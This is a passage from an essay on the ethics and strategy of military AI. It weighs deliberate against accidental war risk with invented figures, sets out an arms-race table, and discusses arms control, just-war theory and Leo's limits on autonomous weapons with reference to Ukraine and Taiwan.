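Someone who judges weapons by their consequences should ask whether a programme lowers the total risk of war, not only the risk of the attack it is meant to deter. Suppose the chance of a deliberate war is 1.0 per cent a year and the chance of an accidental one is 0.1 per cent. A new AI programme makes a deliberate attack less attractive and cuts that risk to 0.7 per cent. But it shortens the time for decisions, which raises the risk of accidental war to 0.5 per cent. The total risk rises from 1.1 to 1.2 per cent a year. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one war rises from about 28 to 30 per cent.

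The programme would have made the country less safe, even though its supporters could truthfully say that it had made a deliberate attack 30 per cent less likely.

The result could change if the two kinds of war were not equally destructive. An accidental war might end sooner because neither government wanted it. With these figures, the programme would reduce expected deaths if an accidental war killed fewer than three quarters as many people as a deliberate one. Safeguards could also change the result if they halved the added risk of accidents, which would bring the accidental risk to 0.3 per cent and lower the total to 1.0 per cent.

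Craig Albert, a Catholic who directs graduate programmes in intelligence and security studies at Augusta University, hopes for roughly this outcome. He wants democracies to keep developing military AI, but with much stronger guardrails. His position is sound if the guardrails work and governments keep them when they are in a hurry. The Pentagon's decision to halve the staff of its weapons testing office makes that less likely.

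Nobody knows the true figures for the attacks any AI programme would prevent or the accidents it might cause, and wargames cannot supply them. A government can still ask the people who propose a weapon to estimate both, since they usually describe the attack in more detail than the accident.

Finnis and his colleagues would object to weighing harms against benefits in this way. They did not think that lives, freedom and justice could be added up on one scale, or that a favourable total could excuse a willingness to kill the innocent. Their objection is strong against a threat to destroy cities but weaker against drones that threaten only an invading army, where the main moral question is whether the weapon will do more harm than good.

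### Matching a rival and opposing a limit

Palantir's claim that adversaries "will proceed" may be a good reason to build a weapon and still be a bad reason to oppose an agreement that nobody should build it. The invented example can show why if we add a rival that might build the same system:

| Who has the programme | Deliberate war | Accidental war | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
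| Only our country | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Only the rival | 1.6% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Both countries | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.9% |

If the rival has the programme, matching it lowers the total from 2.1 to 1.9 per cent, and Karp and Zamiska would be right to recommend it. But a limit that kept the total at 1.1 per cent would make both countries much safer. A rival that would build the weapon if nothing restrained it might still hold back under an agreement. A government that refuses to negotiate because it expects its rival never to stop may be helping to make that prediction come true.

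Opponents of a limit therefore need to show that the rival would refuse it or cheat. Cheating is a serious risk, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. If the probability that the rival breaks the limit undetected is q, the expected risk under the agreement is 1.1 + q per cent, because undetected cheating raises the total from 1.1 to 2.1 per cent. This is lower than 1.9 per cent as long as q is below 0.8.

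The answer depends heavily on how dangerous it is to be the only country without the weapon. If that raised the total risk to 5 per cent, the chance of undetected cheating would have to be below about 20 per cent for the limit to be safer. A country can therefore accept weaker inspections for a weapon it could survive without, as the United States did with biological weapons.

In this example, a country that cared only about avoiding war would have no reason to break the agreement, since building the weapon alone would raise the total from 1.1 to 1.2 per cent. It would only need reassurance that the rival was complying. A government that wanted territory more than peace might have a reason to break it, because it would count a better chance of winning as a gain.

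Matching a rival is also a more modest aim than the supremacy Karp and Zamiska want. A Chinese adviser could make nearly the same argument as theirs, that the Americans will build AI weapons regardless and China must stay ahead to keep the peace. The two countries cannot both stay ahead. Karp and Zamiska can answer that the United States is a democracy that protects individual rights, so its superiority is less dangerous than China's would be. Many people would agree, but China's leaders do not, and their reaction determines whether American superiority reduces the risk of war.

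Karp and Zamiska borrow the American strategist Thomas Schelling's idea that the power to hurt is a form of bargaining power. Schelling also wrote a book with Morton Halperin, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), on the interest enemies share in avoiding a war neither wants. For Schelling, making credible threats and agreeing on limits were parts of the same policy. According to *Commonweal*, China and the United States will probably need some kind of arms control treaty for AI, although it is too early to say what it should contain.

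### Who bears the cost of restraint

A person who refuses to fight may accept the risk to his own life, but a government that refuses puts other people at risk, many of whom never agreed to it. The American theologian Paul Ramsey made this point with the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps a man whom robbers have left half dead on the road. Ramsey asked what the Samaritan should have done if he had arrived during the attack. On this view, the duty to protect a neighbour justifies the use of force.

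Albert similarly argues that democracies must be ready to use AI responsibly in war to protect the dignity Leo defends. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) applies the point to commanders, warning that some accept "foreseeable and avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety". Suppose an autonomous weapon would kill six civilians in an attack and a weapon under human control would kill ten. An officer who chose human control would avoid guilt for one kind of wrong, but four more civilians would die.

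Leo could reply that someone must be answerable for the six deaths, and that people who get used to letting machines decide will use force more often. The second reason is a claim about consequences, so evidence could support or refute it. Without published figures on civilian deaths, the officer's dilemma remains hypothetical. If good evidence showed that following Leo's rule led to more deaths, his defenders would have to explain why the rule was still justified.

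For now, Leo's rule would weaken a defender less than it first appears. Ukrainian interviewees reported a large improvement in hit rates from software that guides a drone after a person has chosen the target, and the rule would probably allow that software. Ukraine would have to give up drones that search for people or vehicles on their own beyond the reach of a pilot. That would weaken its defense where jamming is heavy, but would not leave the country disarmed.

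Giving up a whole class of weapons is riskier. Ukraine surrendered the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain, and Russia later invaded. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine might not have been able to turn the warheads into a working deterrent. Still, its neighbours can reasonably conclude that assurances protect a country less well than the means to defend itself.

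Cusimano Love says that Leo's exception for self-defence covers Ukraine. It is less clear whether "self-defense in the strictest sense" would let an outside power fight for a people under attack. The United Nations Charter allows collective self-defence, in which one state helps another that has been attacked. If Leo accepts this, much of the case for American drones in the Taiwan Strait still holds, subject to his limits on machines, although Taiwan's disputed status complicates the legal argument. If he does not, Taiwan would have to deter China alone.
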